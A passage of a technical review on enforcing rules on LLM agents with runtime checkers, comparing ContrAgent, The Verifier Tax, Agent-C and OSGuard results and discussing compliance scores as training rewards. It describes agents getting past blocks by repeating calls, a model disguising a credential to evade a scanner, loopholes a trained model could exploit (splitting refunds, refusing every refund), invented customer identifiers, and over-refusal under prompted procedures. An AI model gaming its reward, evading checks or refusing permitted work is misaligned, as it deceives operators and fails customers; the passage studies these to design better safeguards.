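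Ending a run early lowers its score partly because any required step that never happens counts as a violation. A run that stops halfway fails every constraint that requires a step in the second half, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the agent behaved worse up to that point. A shop may still accept an unfinished refund in order to stop an agent that has broken the same rule three times.

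Letting a repeated call through worked well here because the models rarely repeated a blocked call, and a wrong call to the benchmark's arithmetic tools harmed nobody. It would be a poor choice for the approval clause, since an agent acting on an attacker's instructions could get past the block by repeating the call. Allowing repeats suits rules whose violations do little harm or whose formula may be wrong. Answers improved by an average of 1.9 percentage points, much less than compliance did.

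### Enforcing operating procedures

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent live on SOPBench, with 40 tasks in each of seven customer-service domains. The procedure permits the customer's goal in some tasks and forbids it in others. "Success" is the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and "safety" is the share of forbidden tasks in which the goal was correctly blocked. The agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), and the figures are means over the domains.

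| Condition | Success | Safety | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The model judge was as safe as ContrAgent, but it blocked so many permitted requests that the agent completed only a quarter of them. Putting the procedure in the prompt made the agent refuse too often, especially when the procedure was long. With ten or more constraints, success under prompting fell to 18%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 77% or above for every length. Prompting also needs a capable model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, safety under prompting dropped to 45%, but ContrAgent's stayed at 98%.

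The agent in the 32% condition had not been told the procedure, so that figure doesn't measure how often it disobeys a rule it knows. The comparison with the 98% condition also leaves out the setup a company would normally use, with the policy in the prompt and the checker running as well. The experiment shows that exact rules can stop forbidden actions without interfering with permitted ones. It doesn't test whether people can get those rules right, because the contracts came from the same procedures that determine which tasks SOPBench forbids.

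In healthcare, success fell from 90% to 83% because the agent didn't try again after being told that a call was blocked, though it could have. In the university domain, safety reached only 83%, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to scoring that couldn't distinguish permitted changes from forbidden ones.

### The verifier tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a study on τ-bench, seems to contradict these results. It reports that a verifier stopped up to 94% of non-compliant actions, yet in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly. The study covered 2,970 episodes with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the version with the most supervision, one copy of the model plans, a second proposes an action, and a third checks it against a list of policy rules. The second copy may revise a rejected action. After three rejections in one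 turn, the last proposal goes through anyway.

Dantas and colleagues explain the low figure by saying that blocked agents found other unsafe routes. The results for agents with no verifier make that doubtful:

| Model and domain | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
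| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Almost no task ended safely even when nothing blocked the agent, so the verifier can't have caused the low rate. It even raised GLM-4-9B's airline result slightly. That leaves the question of why a verifier that stopped 94% of violations helped so little.

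The 94.1% figure comes from one model in one domain, GPT-OSS-20B in retail. A program that audited the traces found made-up or unretrieved identifiers in 93.7% of that model's retail episodes. The two figures can't refer to the same violations. If the verifier had blocked 94.1% of the violations the audit counted, it would have blocked about 16 for each one that got through, which would take well over 4,000 rejections in those episodes alone. The whole study recorded only 2,414 series of rejections, more than 95% of which contained a single rejection. The verifier probably caught most of the violations it checked for but missed most of those the audit counted.

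Its instructions support this explanation. They tell the verifier to approve every tool that searches for a user, because the agent needs such tools to identify the customer. In one run without a verifier, a customer hesitated to share personal details, and the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The search returned an account, and the agent completed the task with full reward. A verifier following those instructions would have approved that search.

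The audit may also be too strict. It flags any identifier that is "not grounded in retrieved environment state". Taken literally, that includes an order number the customer typed into the chat, which the agent is entitled to use. If the program applies the definition literally, many ordinary runs would count as unsafe, which would help explain the safe success rate of zero.

In Sah and colleagues' experiments, a rejection by itself seems to have lowered an agent's success rate only slightly. Among the episodes with a planner and verifier, those without any error or rejection succeeded 21.3% of the time, and those with only rejections 18.7%. Success fell to 7.7% when the agent also made invalid tool calls. Sah and colleagues conclude that agents struggle to recover from a rejection, since success after one was usually around 20% or lower, but these models rarely succeeded even without one.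 Letting the last proposal through after three rejections made almost no difference, because it happened in only 28 episodes.

The evidence is clearer for the extra computation, which is the "tax" in the paper's title. The supervised agents needed 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls and 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Part of this increase comes from the planner, which has nothing to do with safety.

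ContrAgent's figures look so much better for several reasons. Its checker applies exact rules, whereas the verifier was a small model following a prompt. Its agent completed 91% of the permitted tasks unaided, while the agents in the τ-bench study completed 5% to 29% of all tasks. A forbidden SOPBench task should end with nothing happening, so a single block is enough, but on τ-bench the agent must still find a permitted way to finish. Xiao and colleagues' 90% and 98% come from different tasks, so they don't measure how often one task ended both safely and successfully.

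Agent-C is a closer comparison because it ran on the same benchmark and also counted only compliant completions. With Qwen3-8B, which is about the size of GLM-4-9B, it completed 42.1% of the retail tasks. The two studies used different models to play the customer and defined violations differently, so the gap between their results can't be attributed to the checkers alone. Agent-C's result still shows that an agent can complete tasks on τ-bench under strict enforcement, even with a small model.

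*OSGuard* (2026) also had a weak guardrail, for agents that operate a computer. On tasks with added hazards, safe success was 62.2% with and without the guardrail, while unsafe completions fell from 37.8% to 33.3%. These percentages fit 45 runs. The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe success, halted another unsafe run, and halted one run that would have succeeded. Most unsafe runs stayed unsafe, so better recovery after a block would have changed little.

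Sah and colleagues propose to replace part of the verifier with a program that rejects any identifier missing from earlier tool results. That is a parametric property. With an exception for what the customer supplied, it could be written as

G ∀i (acts_on(i) → O (returned(i) ∨ customer_gave(i)))

The monitor would need only a table of the identifiers seen so far. But if the search for "John Doe" returns an account number, that number counts as returned, so the property allows the agent to act on it. The property therefore has to cover the arguments of lookups as well as the calls that change data, and require that the name and postcode in a search come from the customer.

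### How the evidence has been graded

Dantas and colleagues graded the field's nine main claims with GRADE, a system from medical research that rates confidence in a finding as High, Moderate, Low or Very Low. They rated two claims Moderate and the other seven Very Low, which means that further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. They say that the claim about the verifier tax rests on a single study and needs independent replication. Given the baseline results above, a replication should also compare the verifier's definition of a violation with the auditor's.

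The review also rates the risk of bias in each of its 38 studies: low in six, moderate in 14, high in 12, and not applicable in six that made no testable claim about verification. The review has gaps. One person did the original screening. When three of the review's authors screened the results of a repeated search in September 2026, all three accepted 11 papers that the review doesn't contain.

The 38 studies include AgentSpec, Agent-C and *The Verifier Tax*, but not AgentLTL or ContrAgent, so these grades don't apply to the results on warnings or on SOPBench. Those results have similar weaknesses, because each comes from one study by the people who built the tool.

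### Using the score as a training reward

A checker's score can also be part of the reward used to train a model. Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, on 300 tasks built from 15 simplified procedures of three to seven tool calls. For each task, the model produced 16 attempts, and training made the better-scoring ones more likely. The compliance score made up half of the reward, while answer correctness and closeness to a reference trace made up a quarter each.

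| Test tasks | Compliance before | Compliance after | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained patterns, new values (83) | 0.564 | 0.850 | 4.8% | 67.5% |
| Unseen patterns (39) | 0.628 | 0.803 | 7.7% | 46.2% |
| Unseen tool names (39) | 0.647 | 0.772 | 23.1% | 61.5% |
| Full benchmark (360) | 0.562 | 0.775 | 13.4% | 57.2% |

The compliance score gives a model credit for a partly correct procedure, which a test of the final answer alone can't do. The gains on unseen patterns and tool names suggest that the model learned more than a list of calls. Its average number of tool calls on the full benchmark also fell from 50.5 to 9.1. The untrained model had been looping and repeatedly breaking the same ordering rules, so part of the compliance gain came from stopping this repetition.

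The evidence is thin. Correct answers on the 39 tasks with unseen patterns rose from 3 to 18, but those tasks come from only two kinds of procedure, and the result comes from one training run of one model. The trained model was compared only with the untrained one, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the compliance score and how much from rewarding correct answers. The trained model still solved none of the tasks that combine nested loops with branching.

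More generally, a model trained on a score may learn to satisfy the formula without doing what its author meant. Under the refund policy, it could keep its score high by splitting a refund to avoid the approval clause, sending an email that contains only an order number, or refusing every refund. An agent that isn't trained on the score may use one of these loopholes by chance, but training reinforces whatever raises the score.

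The refusals that passed Elkoussy and Perez's grounding test were a mild form of this, and they occurred without any training. Blocking creates a similar pressure. In the OpenAI case from the first section, the model disguised a credential to get past the scanner that had stopped it.

In the training experiment, correct answers rose with compliance, so the model probably wasn't just exploiting the formulas. But conditions were unusually favourable, because a program supplied the right answer and the right sequence of calls for every task, and the constraints came from that sequence. A shop has no such reference for a conversation with an angry customer, and its formulas may misstate its policy.

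A team that trains on its properties should therefore keep some of them out of the reward. For instance, it could reward the agent for getting approval for each refund above $100, and check the total refunded on each order without including that check in the reward. If violations of the first rule fall while unapproved totals above $100 become more common, the agent has learned to split refunds.
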